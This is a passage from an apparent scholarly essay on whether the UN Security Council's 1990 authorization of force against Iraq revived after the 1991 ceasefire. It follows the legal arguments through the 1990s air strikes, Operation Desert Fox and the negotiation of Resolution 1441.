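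Fry agrees with John Yoo, an American law professor who defended the invasion, that an open-ended authorization continues until the Council ends it. Sean Murphy, another American law professor, had pointed out that the Council never formally terminated the permissions for Korea or Rhodesia, yet nobody thinks states may still use them. Fry concedes that such permissions probably "peter out", but argues that the one in Resolution 678 could not, because the words "remain valid" tied it to conditions that Iraq had not met.

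The counterargument is that Resolution 687 replaced the terms of Resolution 686. Christine Gray, a British authority on the law of force, accepted that operative paragraph 4 of Resolution 686 let the coalition go on using force, but only until the April resolution superseded it. The sequence of resolutions supports her. In March the Council wanted "a definitive end to the hostilities" and set preliminary conditions for it. In April it returned to the same subjects, with new provisions on missing people, property and liability, and replaced the improvised truce with a formal one. India's delegate described Resolution 687 as an improvement because the earlier ceasefire had been open-ended and conditional. The Congressional Research Service, in *Iraq-Kuwait* (1991), likewise told the US Congress that Resolution 686 provided for "a cessation of hostilities" and Resolution 687 for "a comprehensive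 cease-fire".

Fry answers that nothing in either text calls the March arrangement temporary, and that speeches cannot override clear words. But his reading is hard to accept because it implies that the permission was fully in force on April 7, 1991, the day after Iraq accepted the terms. The coalition could then lawfully have resumed bombing that morning over something as minor as missing library books, and the formal ceasefire would have had no legal effect on the coalition.

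His reading also fits badly with the reasons governments gave for the 2003 invasion, which concerned Iraq's suspected weapons. The March 1991 demands barely touched on weapons. Fry suggests that hiding them could count as a "provocative" act or as a failure to help identify chemical and biological weapons in Kuwait, Iraq or the adjacent waters. Within Iraq, however, the demand for help covered only areas where coalition forces were "present temporarily", and it was evidently meant to protect soldiers from mines and gas shells. Fry acknowledges that neither the American nor the British government relied on Resolution 686 in this way, and finds this a mystery. Their lawyers probably thought Resolution 687 had superseded it.

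### Broken treaties and broken armistices

Lawyers who favored revival needed a rule under which one side's violation frees the other, and the law of treaties has one. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a material breach of a treaty between two states entitles the injured state to terminate the treaty or suspend its operation. A breach is material if it violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose" of the treaty. Disarmament was essential to Resolution 687. So if the resolution worked like a treaty, an Iraqi refusal to disarm would let the coalition suspend the ceasefire, and the permission to fight would return.

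Each step of this argument has a problem. A Council resolution binds states because the Charter obliges them to carry out the Council's decisions, not because they agreed to its terms, and even Fry, who uses treaty rules to interpret resolutions, grants that resolutions have no parties. Iraq did accept the terms of this resolution, which makes it more like a contract than most. But Article 60 has stricter rules for treaties among many states. The other parties can end such a treaty altogether only by unanimous agreement, and a single state specially affected by the breach can only suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. The convention also requires a state to give notice first, normally three months, and to seek a peaceful settlement if the other side objects.

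A more basic problem is that Article 60 releases a state only from duties under the broken treaty, and the ban on force comes from the Charter. A coalition state that suspended Resolution 687 would still need permission to attack, and whether it had that permission is the question in dispute.

The law of armistices is a closer fit because it deals with fighting. Article 40 of the Hague Regulations, the rules of land warfare that states adopted in 1907, provides that a "serious violation" of an armistice by one party gives the other "the right of denouncing it" and, in urgent cases, of "recommencing hostilities immediately". Yoo compared the formal ceasefire of 1991 to an armistice. The comparison is reasonable, within limits, because the Council chose a term from the law of war and had itself permitted the war that the ceasefire interrupted.

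Mills and Trapp object that these rules come from a time when states had a general right to go to war, which the Charter has since taken away. Under the neighboring Article 36, if an armistice has no fixed duration, either side may resume fighting at any time after due warning. Applied to Resolution 687, that rule would have allowed the coalition to attack Iraq without any Iraqi breach, and Iraq to attack the coalition too. Nobody argued for that. Anyone who relies on Article 40 therefore has to explain why it survives when Article 36 does not.

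Korea offers a practical test because the Council authorized force there in 1950 and an armistice halted the war in 1953. Jules Lobel and Michael Ratner, two American lawyers, wrote in 1999 that nobody would seriously claim that a flagrant North Korean violation of the armistice created a right to bomb the country under the 1950 resolution. Fry replies that the Korean War may never technically have ended, but he admits that leaving such old permissions available would cause serious instability.

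### Who made the ceasefire?

Both analogies assume that the coalition was a party to an agreement with Iraq. Some evidence supports this. Bush decided to stop the fighting, the generals negotiated the truce on the ground, and in Resolution 686 the Council only "took note" of the suspension. Ruth Wedgwood, an American law professor who supported the use of force, relied on that passage to argue that the coalition, not the UN, had made the original ceasefire. Paragraph 33 of Resolution 687 also names Kuwait and the states cooperating with it as one side of the formal ceasefire.

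Mills and Trapp argue that the ceasefire was between Iraq and the Council, which acted on behalf of Kuwait and the UN's members. The Council set the terms, Iraq sent its acceptance to the Council and the Secretary-General, and the inspectors worked under a plan that the Council had to approve. On this account, any dispute about compliance concerned a Council resolution, and only the Council could decide how to respond to a breach.

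Their account needs some adjustment to fit OP33, because the Council was not a belligerent. The ceasefire was between the belligerents, but the Council imposed Iraq's duty to disarm, and Iraq owed that duty mainly to the Council. If Iraqi troops had fired on coalition forces, those forces could have defended themselves under Article 51 without arguing that the earlier authorization had revived. If Iraq hid a missile from inspectors, it defied the Council, and OP34 reserved the "further steps" to the Council. Fry is right that OP34 doesn't contain the word "only" and doesn't expressly forbid states to act. It didn't need to, because the Charter already forbids them to act without permission.

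Even if the coalition was the true party to the ceasefire, its right to fight had come from the Council, so ending the ceasefire could restore no more than the Council had authorized. The only way around this is to treat the 1991 war as self-defense, as some lawyers did at the time. But the right of self-defense depended on an armed attack, and Iraq's attack on Kuwait was over.

### The reverse veto

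If the permission did outlast the ceasefire, whether suspended or in full force, any permanent member could veto a resolution to end it. David Caron, an American professor of international law, called this problem the "reverse veto" in a 1993 article on the Council's legitimacy.

Granting a permission and ending one both take nine votes and no veto. Suppose that fourteen members vote for a draft and one permanent member votes against. The draft fails, but the result depends on what was in it:

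| Draft put to the vote | Result of a 14–1 vote with one veto |
|---|---|
| Grant a new permission to use force | No permission exists |
| End a permission that has no time limit | The permission continues |
| Renew a permission that is about to expire | The permission ends |

Ending the 1990 permission would have required nine votes, as granting it had, so its opponents could have failed even without an American or British veto. Twelve members voted for Resolution 678. If four of them had later changed their minds, the remaining eight would have been too few to grant the permission again, but it would have stayed in force.

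The same was true of the sanctions, which nobody disputed were still in force. Because OP22 required the Council's agreement that Iraq had disarmed, one permanent member could keep the ban on Iraqi exports in place by refusing to agree. The Council also promised periodic reviews, including one every sixty days, but a review that ended in deadlock left the sanctions unchanged.

A sunset clause changes what happens when the Council is deadlocked. If OP2 of Resolution 678 had permitted force only until January 15, 1992, the coalition would have needed nine votes and no veto to continue after that date. China, which had abstained in November 1990, or the Soviet Union could have ended the permission by voting against renewal, and any seven members could have ended it by abstaining. But Iraq could have tried to hold out until the deadline, and a permanent member could have refused to renew for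 reasons unrelated to Iraq. A longer term would reduce these risks, and so might a clause that let nine members end the permission early by a vote that could not be vetoed.

In operative paragraph 4 of Resolution 686, the Council tried to limit the permission by tying it to Iraq's compliance. This was a weaker limit than an end date because someone had to determine whether Iraq had complied. A permanent member could veto a finding by the Council, and if each government could judge for itself, the states using force would decide when their own permission ended.

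## 1991 to 1998: air strikes under the old permission

The United States attacked Iraq from the air several times between 1991 and 1998, usually with British help and at first with French help too. The Council did not vote to permit any of these attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* lists four kinds of Iraqi conduct that led to them: obstructing weapons inspectors, involvement in terrorism, defying the no-fly zones, and moving troops in ways that threatened Kuwait or Iraq's own people. The governments gave different legal grounds for different attacks, and they relied on the permission of November 1990 mainly for enforcing disarmament.

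### Resolution 688 and the no-fly zones

In March 1991 Kurds in northern Iraq and Shia in the south rebelled, and the Iraqi army crushed them. On April 5, two days after setting the ceasefire terms, the Council adopted Resolution 688. *Armed Force in Iraq*, a briefing from the American Society of International Law, quotes its main demands, that Iraq end the repression and give humanitarian organizations "immediate access". The Council found a threat to peace in the region but did not cite Chapter VII or authorize anyone to act. White and Cryer (1999), in *Unilateral Enforcement of Resolution 687*, point out that even this cautious text had less support than any other resolution of the crisis. Cuba, Yemen and Zimbabwe voted against it, and China and India abstained. The American representative assured the Council that the United States did not intend to interfere in any country's internal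 affairs.

Three days later John Major proposed a "safe haven" for the Kurds inside Iraq. He said that no resolution beyond 688 was needed, and President Bush agreed. About 15,000 Western troops entered northern Iraq, while the United States, Britain and France barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel. UN guards replaced the troops within a few months, under an agreement with Iraq, but the air patrols continued. In August 1992 the three governments added a second no-fly zone south of the 32nd parallel, after further attacks on the Marsh Arabs and other minorities there.

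American officials regarded the northern zone as "consistent with" Resolution 688, according to *The UN Iraq–Kuwait Observer Mission and the Southern No-fly Zone, 1991–2003*. That is a weaker claim than saying the Council had permitted it. Britain's foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, said in 1992 that not every British, American or French action had to be "underwritten by a specific provision in a UN resolution", because international law recognized "extreme humanitarian need". In 2003, Britain's Attorney-General, Lord Goldsmith, gave the same humanitarian ground as the underlying justification for the zones, but conceded that the doctrine was controversial.

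It is a little surprising that the governments did not rely more on Resolution 678. If it still let them use force to restore peace "in the area", it would have been a firmer basis for intervening than Resolution 688, which did not authorize force. Zedalis (1999), in *Dealing with the Weapons Inspections Crisis in Iraq*, argues that the coalition's decision to go back to the Council in April 1991 shows that it did not think it could carry on by itself. The argument is somewhat persuasive, although the governments intervened even without authorization in Resolution 688.

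Two later attacks also had little to do with the 1990 permission. In June 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at a target near Baghdad after a failed Iraqi plot to kill former president Bush in Kuwait, and claimed self-defense under Article 51. White and Cryer consider this an illegal reprisal, because the plot had failed two months earlier and the strike was meant to punish. In September 1996, after Iraqi forces entered the Kurdish zone, the United States struck military targets in southern Iraq and extended the southern zone north to the 33rd parallel. President Bill Clinton said he wanted Saddam Hussein to "pay a price for the latest act of brutality". Britain supported the extension but France did not.

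### Fleischhauer's two conditions

The legal theory behind the disarmament strikes came partly from within the UN. In August 1991, in Resolution 707, the Council condemned Iraq's failure to disarm as a "material breach" of Resolution 687, and it repeated the finding in presidential statements in 1992. That August Carl-August Fleischhauer, the UN's legal counsel, advised the Secretary-General on whether states could use force against Iraq again. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, summarizes his opinion. (Such opinions do not bind member states, which rely on their own lawyers.)

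Fleischhauer noted that Resolution 678 limited the use of force by purpose and not by time. In his view, Resolution 687 had not ended the permission, expressly or by inference. The permission would lapse only when the Council was satisfied that Iraq had met all its obligations. Until then the ceasefire suspended it, because the promise to stop fighting was a legal obligation that lasted as long as its conditions were met. A sufficiently serious Iraqi violation could remove the basis for the ceasefire and allow force again.

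Fleischhauer then set two conditions. The Council had to agree that Iraq had violated its obligations and consider the violation serious enough to destroy the basis of the ceasefire. It could record both findings in a presidential statement instead of a resolution, but the statement had to make clear that the Council considered states justified in using all means they deemed appropriate. Individual governments could "under no circumstances" make the assessment. He reasoned that because the Council had given the original permission, only the Council could decide to return to it.

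The opinion helped the United States and Britain by keeping the 1990 permission alive, but its second condition removed much of that benefit. Under Fleischhauer's reading, governments cannot use the permission until the Council acts, so a veto can block its use. This largely solves the problem of the reverse veto, which would return in full if each government could decide for itself that a breach had occurred. Allowing a presidential statement also helped the two governments less than it might seem, because such statements need consensus and any of the Council's fifteen members can block them.

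### January 1993

Five months later the Council came close to meeting these conditions. On January 7, 1993, Iraq barred UNSCOM, the special commission inspecting its weapons sites, from using Habbaniyah airfield. Iraqis had also crossed into Kuwait without permission, and Iraq had not removed six police posts from the Kuwaiti side of the demilitarized zone. In a presidential statement on January 8, the Council called the restrictions on UN flights a material breach of Resolution 687. It issued another statement on January 11, and in both it warned Iraq directly of "serious consequences", which it had only hinted at in earlier statements.

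American, British and French aircraft carried out strikes on Iraq from January 13 to 18, 1993. On January 14 the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, said that the forces involved had "received a mandate from the Security Council, according to resolution 678". He said that the raid was a response to Iraq's violation of the ceasefire resolution and that it conformed to the UN Charter. The Iraq Inquiry treats his statement as an explicit acknowledgment that the permission to use force had revived.

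Boutros-Ghali's endorsement is the best piece of evidence for revival from the 1990s. He had Fleischhauer's opinion and presumably thought that the Council had satisfied it. But only the Council can give permission to use force, and it is doubtful that its statements met the second condition. The Council had warned of consequences, but it had not said who would impose them or that states would be justified in using any means they thought appropriate.

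White and Cryer note that the raids were also partly a response to Iraqi threats to the no-fly zones, which the Council had never authorized. France took part at the start, but Lobel and Ratner (1999), in *By passing the Security Council*, cite a newspaper report of January 21 that France thought an American raid had exceeded the UN resolutions. The participating governments therefore disagreed about how much the revived permission covered.

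### The search for a finding, 1996 to 1998

British government lawyers adopted a test close to Fleischhauer's. In November 1997 John Morris, the attorney general, told the new prime minister, Tony Blair, that an "essential precondition" for using force was a Council statement, express or implied, that Iraq had breached the ceasefire gravely enough to undermine it. According to government files reported by Declassified UK, a British news site, Morris would accept force without such a statement only if the international community as a whole agreed that Iraq had in effect repudiated the ceasefire. Blair's private secretary, John Holmes, advised him that they could regard the legal arguments as "misplaced" but that the arguments "cannot be ignored".

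The United States and Britain had been trying to obtain such a finding since at least June 1996, when they urged the Council to declare Iraq in material breach. The Council refused then, and again in November 1997 and early 1998. Lobel and Ratner write that Britain did not argue that the declaration was unnecessary until it was clear that the Council would not make it. The Foreign Office's legal advice had not changed. Its legal adviser, Franklin Berman, wrote on February 12, 1998, that a suitable new resolution was indispensable. Blair noted that he found the law officers' advice "unconvincing", and told a meeting a week later that he did not want everything to depend on another resolution.

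By then the two governments were openly threatening to attack unless Iraq let inspectors into its presidential palaces. On February 6 they announced that they would use "all necessary measures", the Council's own phrase for force. White and Cryer argue that the threat itself was unlawful, because Article 2(4) forbids threats as well as attacks and the Council had not authorized either. The threat may also have worked. Kofi Annan, who had succeeded Boutros-Ghali, flew to Baghdad and signed an agreement on inspections on February 23, and both he and the French president, Jacques Chirac, acknowledged that American and British pressure had helped.

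The Council unanimously endorsed the agreement on March 2 in Resolution 1154, acting under Chapter VII, and warned that any violation would have the "severest consequences for Iraq". It did not find Iraq in breach, specify the consequences or authorize states to impose them. Several members said the sponsors had assured them the text contained no automaticity, meaning that an Iraqi violation would not by itself permit force. Russia told the Council that any "hint of automaticity" had been excluded. China, Brazil, Sweden, Kenya and Costa Rica took a similar position.

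The day after the vote, Thomas Pickering, who had helped to draft Resolution 678 and was now an under secretary of state, told reporters that in the American view a material breach would mean the ceasefire's ban on force "was no longer in effect". A State Department spokesman, James Rubin, called the final wording of Resolution 1154 less relevant than private discussions. Those discussions were a weak basis for claiming the other governments' consent, because these governments had voted for the wording and many had explained in public what they thought it meant.

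Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM in stages that August and October. On November 5, in Resolution 1205, the Council condemned this as a "flagrant violation" of Resolution 687 and decided to remain "actively seized of the matter". It did not repeat the threat of consequences, use the words "material breach" or authorize force. In the debate, France, Russia, Brazil, Sweden and Kenya stressed that the Council must keep control of what happened next.

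| Council text | Finding about Iraq | Warning | Permission to use force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 688, April 1991 | Repression threatens regional peace | None | None |
| Presidential statements, January 1993 | Material breach | "Serious consequences" | None stated |
| Resolution 1154, March 1998 | None | "Severest consequences" for any violation | None |
| Resolution 1205, November 1998 | "Flagrant violation" | None | None |

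### Operation Desert Fox

American and British forces were about to attack on November 14 when Iraq promised to let the inspectors resume work. Iraq then obstructed some inspections, and on December 16, while the Council was still in discussions, the two countries began Operation Desert Fox. The bombing lasted seventy hours, until December 19, and hit almost a hundred sites. Blair told Parliament, "I have no doubt that we have the proper legal authority".

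According to a Cabinet Office note of November 20, if Iraq again failed to cooperate, the legal basis for force would rest on the words "flagrant violation" in Resolution 1205. Declassified UK calls the British argument "spurious", because the lawyers had said for a year that Council backing was necessary and the Council had not authorized force. That criticism is slightly overstated, because Morris's test did not require a new authorization, and the Council's finding could be implicit. Resolution 1205 clearly met the first half of the test, since the Council had found a breach.

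The second half is the difficulty. The Council had repeatedly declined to use the term "material breach", knowing how American and British officials would use it, so it hardly chose "flagrant violation" by accident. Lobel and Ratner consider the choice of words legally significant for that reason. The finding was also out of date by December, because it concerned Iraq's refusal to cooperate in the autumn, which Iraq had withdrawn on November 14. The Council had not yet judged the new obstruction when the bombing began.

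Russia and China condemned the strikes as an "unprovoked act of force" that violated the Charter. Costa Rica, Sweden, Brazil and Kenya also objected. Lobel and Ratner count only Japan as speaking in support of the United States and Britain, while Declassified UK adds Portugal. France, which had joined them in bombing Iraq in 1993, took no part this time. By mid-January, when inspections had stopped, it was calling for an end to the embargo.

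### The argument among scholars

Ruth Wedgwood defended the American position months before Desert Fox, on the grounds that the coalition, not the UN, had made the 1991 ceasefire. By Zedalis's account, she concluded that the countries that had fought the war could decide whether to resume it, and also argued that the January 1993 strikes had set a precedent for using force to protect inspections. In *The Enforcement of Security Council Resolution 687* (1998), Wedgwood also argued that material breach is an objective test, like the one in the law of treaties. Russia's ambassador had said in 1998 that only another invasion of Kuwait would count as a material breach, but Wedgwood answered that the Council had used the term for interference with inspection flights in January 1993.

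Wedgwood was right about that, and Lobel and Ratner's reply is not fully convincing. They say that the 1993 raids also concerned the Kuwaiti border, which the Council had guaranteed, and so do not show that obstructing inspectors would have been enough. But the January 8 statement specifically addressed the flights. They reply more convincingly that the Council had made the finding. Under an objective test, a claim of breach can be right or wrong, but that does not entitle individual governments to decide the claim and then go to war over it.

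Edwin Williamson, a former legal adviser to the State Department, made a different case in a March 1998 response to Kirgis (1998), in *The Legal Background on the Use of Force*. He argued that as long as Iraq went back on its promises to disarm, the threat to peace remained, and so one of the goals of Resolution 678 was still unmet. His argument does not depend on the law of ceasefires. It also has no obvious stopping point, a problem that had already come up in the 1950 dispute over restoring peace in Korea.

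Lobel and Ratner proposed that the Council must authorize force clearly, and that a lasting ceasefire ends the authorization unless the Council says otherwise. They argued for clear authorization on the grounds that vague wording often hides a disagreement, and that the narrower reading should prevail until members agree to a wider war. The Council showed that it could be explicit during the 1990s, when it used "all necessary means" or a close equivalent for Somalia, Haiti, Rwanda and Bosnia.

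For the second rule, they distinguish a pause of days or weeks from an arrangement meant to end the fighting for good, and they place the ceasefire of April 1991 in the second group. They add that the first American draft of Resolution 687 would have authorized coalition states to use "all necessary means" to guarantee Kuwait's border, and that other members rejected this as going too far. India and China had abstained on the March resolution because it continued the permission to use force, yet both voted for Resolution 687. It would be odd if the Council had refused to let individual states enforce the border but meant to leave them free to enforce every disarmament clause by bombing.

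They also compare open-ended Council permissions with emergency powers in American law. President Harry Truman declared an emergency during the Korean War in 1950, and for more than 25 years presidents used it to justify measures that had nothing to do with Korea. Congress ended almost all such authority in 1976.

The same problem arose over Kosovo. In September 1998, in Resolution 1199, the Council demanded that Yugoslavia end its security forces' attacks on civilians there, and said it would "consider further action" if Yugoslavia refused. The resolution did not mention force, and Russia said it had voted for the text on that understanding. Two weeks later Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said the resolution gave NATO the legal grounds to attack. Nico Krisch, an international lawyer, treated Kosovo and Iraq together in a 1999 article and called the practice "unilateral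 enforcement of the collective will". The phrase describes the problem well, because a government can truthfully say that the Council wants Iraq to disarm even if the Council does not want a war to achieve it. If members learn that any firm demand may later be used to justify bombing, they have good reason to stop making such demands.

### Can silence extend a mandate?

The argument that the Council's acquiescence can count as authorization starts from the fact that its members often prefer to let something happen without voting for it. Jane Stromseth, an American law professor, thought the vagueness of Resolution 688 useful because it let China tolerate the safe haven without formally approving it. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, argued that the Council could authorize a regional operation afterward, or even by just "taking note"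 of it. Some scholars said much the same about the West African intervention in Liberia in 1990. Practice had already changed the Charter's rule on abstentions. The law of treaties also allows later practice to affect the meaning of a text if it "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation".

White and Cryer give practical reasons for distrusting silence. States may keep quiet because they are relieved that a crisis has passed, do not want to take sides, or have no stake in the dispute. Tolerating an act is different from accepting that it was lawful. Lobel and Ratner add that an abstaining member has at least chosen to let a particular text pass, while a Council that fails to condemn an attack may simply be unable to act. For example, the Council's silence after India seized the Portuguese territory of Goa in 1961 could not sensibly be read as approval, because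 seven members had supported a call for a ceasefire and withdrawal and the Soviet Union had vetoed it.

The Council's silence is especially poor evidence of acquiescence when the states doing the bombing hold a veto. The United States and Britain could have blocked any resolution condemning Desert Fox, so the absence of one doesn't show what the other thirteen members thought. A rule that let acquiescence extend a mandate would therefore favor the states best able to prevent the Council from objecting.

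Practice can still help show what an unclear text means if the Council's members broadly agree about that practice. The January 1993 strikes arguably meet this condition, at least for short raids after the Council itself has found a material breach. Russia, China and several elected members said at the time of the December 1998 strikes that the Council had not permitted them, so those strikes do not meet it. In his advice of March 2003, Goldsmith nevertheless listed both as occasions when governments had relied on the revival argument to use force.

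## November 2002: Resolution 1441 and the question it left open

No UN inspectors searched for weapons in Iraq in the four years after Operation Desert Fox. In December 1999 the Council created a new inspection body, UNMOVIC, to replace UNSCOM, but China, France and Russia abstained and Iraq did not accept the terms. On September 12, 2002, President George W. Bush asked the General Assembly to confront Iraq's defiance of the UN. Within days Iraq offered to readmit inspectors. The Council then negotiated for eight weeks and unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 on November 8, without settling whether the resolution authorized the use of force.

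### What the negotiators wanted

The United States believed it already had authority to use force against Iraq and wanted a new resolution that would not remove that authority. It refused any duty to return to the Council for a further decision. France and Russia refused any text under which an Iraqi breach would automatically permit force. Jeremy Greenstock, then the British ambassador to the UN, calls the two positions "irreconcilable" in the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK Strategy and Options, September to November 2002*, which reconstructs the negotiation from British government files.

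France was less committed to the Council's control over the use of force than its public position suggested. John Holmes, by then ambassador in Paris, reported in October that France would support a war if inspections ran their course and Iraq seriously misbehaved, and that another member's veto would not deter it. He later told the Iraq Inquiry that the French were "a little bit wary" of arguing that only the Council could ever authorize military action.

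Britain's position was between those of the two sides, and it changed. Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, at first wanted a single resolution, because requiring two would give Russia and France "a veto on military action". By October 16 he was writing to Tony Blair that Britain would "have to settle for a two resolution approach". Greenstock told John Negroponte, the American ambassador, that Britain was "extremely unlikely" to find a legal basis for war without a further resolution. The Americans accepted that Britain needed a further resolution but did not want the text to say so. Yet on October 17 Blair, Straw and the defence secretary met and concluded that if a veto blocked the further resolution, Britain and the United States would act anyway.

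Washington could have had a clearer text if it had wanted one. Straw told the Inquiry that if the sponsors had accepted a text that simply required a further resolution, "we would have got that in a week".

### "Consider" and "decide"

The first American and British draft, from late September, contained the phrase "all necessary means". Greenstock had already judged such wording a "non-starter" with China, France and Russia. On October 16 the Americans dropped the phrase and offered a new paragraph. If the inspectors reported a breach, the Council would meet immediately to "consider the situation and the need for full compliance" with its resolutions. The Americans would not accept text stating that the Council would "decide" what followed. That same day Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, and David Manning, her British counterpart, discussed wording that would leave it ambiguous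 whether the Council would make that decision.

On October 17 Straw tried to persuade the French foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, to accept the paragraph. Villepin agreed that the text needed some ambiguity and that "decide" was too much for the Americans, but he asked that the Council consider "any necessary measures" as well as the situation. Straw replied that in English political language "consider" was an active verb that implied a later decision, and was stronger than its French equivalent. He also said the Americans accepted that a further meeting implied a further resolution.

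As a point of English this is doubtful, since a committee can consider a proposal for months and decide nothing. But it is good evidence of what Britain told France the paragraph meant. On November 1 Straw went further, telling the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, that the issue would have to return to the Council "to decide what action was required". On October 23 Blair had told Bush that Britain could accept another Council discussion on the understanding that "we would go ahead anyway" if the Council did not authorize action.

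France and Russia had some warning. On November 7, the day before the vote, Straw told Parliament that Britain reserved its right to take military action within international law if, for example, another member vetoed a later resolution. He described the procedure in the draft as complicated but clear.

### The text, paragraph by paragraph

In the preamble to Resolution 1441, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), the Council recalls that Resolution 678 "authorized" states to use all necessary means. This lends some support to the view that the permission was still valid. But the verb is in the past tense, and recalling a permission is weaker than recognizing that it remains valid, which the Council had done in March 1991. The Council also recalls that it had based the ceasefire on Iraq's "acceptance" of the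 1991 terms. After the vote, Negroponte instead said that the ceasefire had been conditional on Iraq's disarmament.

In operative paragraph 1 (OP1), the Council decides that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations, including those under Resolution 687. The United States and Britain had failed to obtain this finding in 1997 and 1998. Under the revival argument, the finding could have been enough to end the ceasefire at once.

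**OP2.** The sponsors added this paragraph to prevent that result. "While acknowledging" the breach, the Council gives Iraq "a final opportunity to comply" with its disarmament obligations and sets up stricter inspections. Iraq had seven days to confirm that it would comply and thirty to declare its weapons programs, and inspections were to resume within forty-five. Unlike the "final opportunity" in Resolution 678, this one has no end date and no authorization of force to follow it.

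Under OP4, "false statements or omissions" in Iraq's declaration "and failure by Iraq at any time to comply" with the resolution and cooperate fully with it "shall constitute a further material breach". Any such breach will be reported to the Council "for assessment" under OP11 and OP12.

This was the most contested paragraph. On November 1 Greenstock warned the Americans that Russia, France and China might be close to agreeing on a triple veto over it. The next day France proposed that a failure would be a further breach "when assessed by the Security Council", so there would be no breach until the Council had found one. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, countered with the wording about reporting "for assessment", under which the failure would already be a breach when it was reported to the Council. The Council's assessment might then mean judging whether the breach was real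 and serious, or only discussing what to do about it. China's ambassador said it was not clear what "assessment" meant in Chinese. Michael Wood, the Foreign Office's legal adviser, told the Iraq Inquiry that Powell had settled the American wording directly with the British and French foreign ministers, and that as far as he knew nobody had asked for legal advice.

The paragraph also leaves some doubt about how much Iraq had to do wrong to be in material breach. Because of the word "and", an error in the declaration might count only if Iraq also failed to cooperate. Negroponte told the other permanent members that an omission alone would not be a material breach. After the vote, Bush said that "any Iraqi non-compliance is serious" and that the world should not debate whether particular instances were serious.

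OP11 requires the heads of UNMOVIC and the International Atomic Energy Agency to report immediately any Iraqi interference or failure to disarm. Under OP12, the Council will then meet immediately to "consider the situation and the need for full compliance" with its resolutions "in order to secure international peace and security". Russia asked for "secure" in place of "restore", arguing that it was not clear peace would need restoring. The change also removed wording that echoed Resolution 678.

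The negotiators argued over who could start this process. France feared that if OP4 referred to "paragraphs 11 or 12", a government could report a breach without going through the inspectors. The sponsors replaced "or" with "and", which they called a substantial change. But in OP12 they kept a reference to reports under "paragraphs 4 or 11", which British officials wanted so that a member state could still make a report.

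In OP13, the Council recalls, "in that context", that it has repeatedly warned Iraq of "serious consequences". The October draft had this warning near the beginning. Its new position after OP12 suggests that any consequences would follow the Council meeting described in OP12. But the Council had used the same words in January 1993, days before American, British and French aircraft bombed Iraq, so its members knew how some governments might understand them.

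Put in order, the paragraphs lead to a point where the text stops:

1. **Is Iraq already in material breach?** Yes (OP1), but it has a final opportunity to comply (OP2).
2. **Does Iraq take the opportunity?** If so, the inspectors complete its disarmament. If not, it commits a further material breach (OP4).
3. **Does the Council learn of it?** The inspectors must report it (OP11), and a member state perhaps may.
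4. **Does the Council meet?** Yes, immediately, to consider the situation (OP12).
5. **Does the Council authorize force?** If so, states may use it. If the Council votes against force, cannot agree or never votes, **the resolution gives no answer.**

Four days after the vote, Straw told Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general, that the Council was basically telling Iraq to "comply or else". Goldsmith replied that the question was who would decide the "or else", according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*. He initially thought only the Council could decide, but later changed his view.

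The importance of the missing answer depends on the status of Resolution 678's authorization. If it lapsed in 1991, the choice between "consider" and "decide" hardly matters, because the Council did not authorize force in Resolution 1441 and the Charter forbids it otherwise. If it was only suspended, a government could argue that the Council had already found the breach and only had to meet. Even then, OP1 supplies only the finding of a breach that Fleischhauer's 1992 opinion required, and the Council did not state anywhere in the text that it considered force justified.

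### What governments said on November 8

All fifteen members spoke after the vote. Their statements, recorded in the UN Security Council's *4644th meeting* (2002), matter more than such speeches usually do, because lawyers consult them when a text is unclear.

Negroponte said that the resolution contained "no 'hidden triggers' and no 'automaticity'" on the use of force, and that any further breach reported by the inspectors or a member state would return to the Council "for discussions". But he added that if the Council failed to act decisively, the resolution "does not constrain any Member State" from defending itself against Iraq or from acting "to enforce relevant United Nations resolutions". Greenstock also said that there was no automaticity and that a breach would return to the Council "for discussion". He said Britain would then expect the Council "to meet its responsibilities".

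"No automaticity" could mean that states needed another Council decision before using force, or only that the Council had to meet first. Most members seem to have understood it the first way, but the American and British statements promised only a meeting, and both ambassadors chose the word "discussion" with care. Negroponte had also given a narrow assurance before the vote, stressing that the United States did not intend to employ the resolution for the "immediate" use of force, according to UN News' *Security Council discusses latest draft resolution on Iraq, plans further talks* (2002).

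The American reservation that Resolution 1441 did not constrain states also did not mean that the resolution authorized them to use force. Any right to enforce the Council's demands had to come from elsewhere, in practice from Resolution 678. Greenstock told the Iraq Inquiry that Britain had relied on the whole series of resolutions since 1990, as it had for the bombing of December 1998, and that up to then no other state had contested that approach on legal grounds. He was wrong on the last point, since Russia and China had said at the time that the bombing violated the Charter.

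The French ambassador, Jean-David Levitte, told the Council that "all ambiguity on this point and all elements of automaticity have disappeared". He said that if the inspectors reported a breach, the Council would evaluate it and "draw the appropriate conclusions". France, Russia and China then issued a joint statement that Resolution 1441 "excludes any automaticity in the use of force" and that, after a report from the inspectors, it would be "for the Council to take a position". The three governments did not explicitly state that force would be unlawful if the Council took no position.

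Some elected members were more direct:

| Member | Position on November 8 |
|---|---|
| Mexico | States may use force only as a last resort and with the Council's "prior explicit authorization" |
| Ireland | "It is for the Council to decide on any ensuing action"; a further breach must meet the definition in the law of treaties |
| Syria | No one should read the resolution as "authorizing any State to use force" |
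| Colombia | The text is not "a resolution to authorize the use of force" |

Syria said it had voted in favor after the United States, Britain, France and Russia assured it that the resolution would not serve as a pretext for striking Iraq. Ireland welcomed similar assurances from the sponsors.

Greenstock was surprised that only Mexico said unequivocally that force would need a new Council decision. He thought France and Russia were vague because they had tried to write this requirement into the text and failed. His explanation has some merit, although he was defending a text he had helped negotiate. Mexico's statement also cannot add a requirement that the Council left out. But the same argument about failed drafts applies to the sponsors, who had tried to include "all necessary means" and had to take it out, so neither side got wording that would have settled the matter.

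### Was the ambiguity useful?

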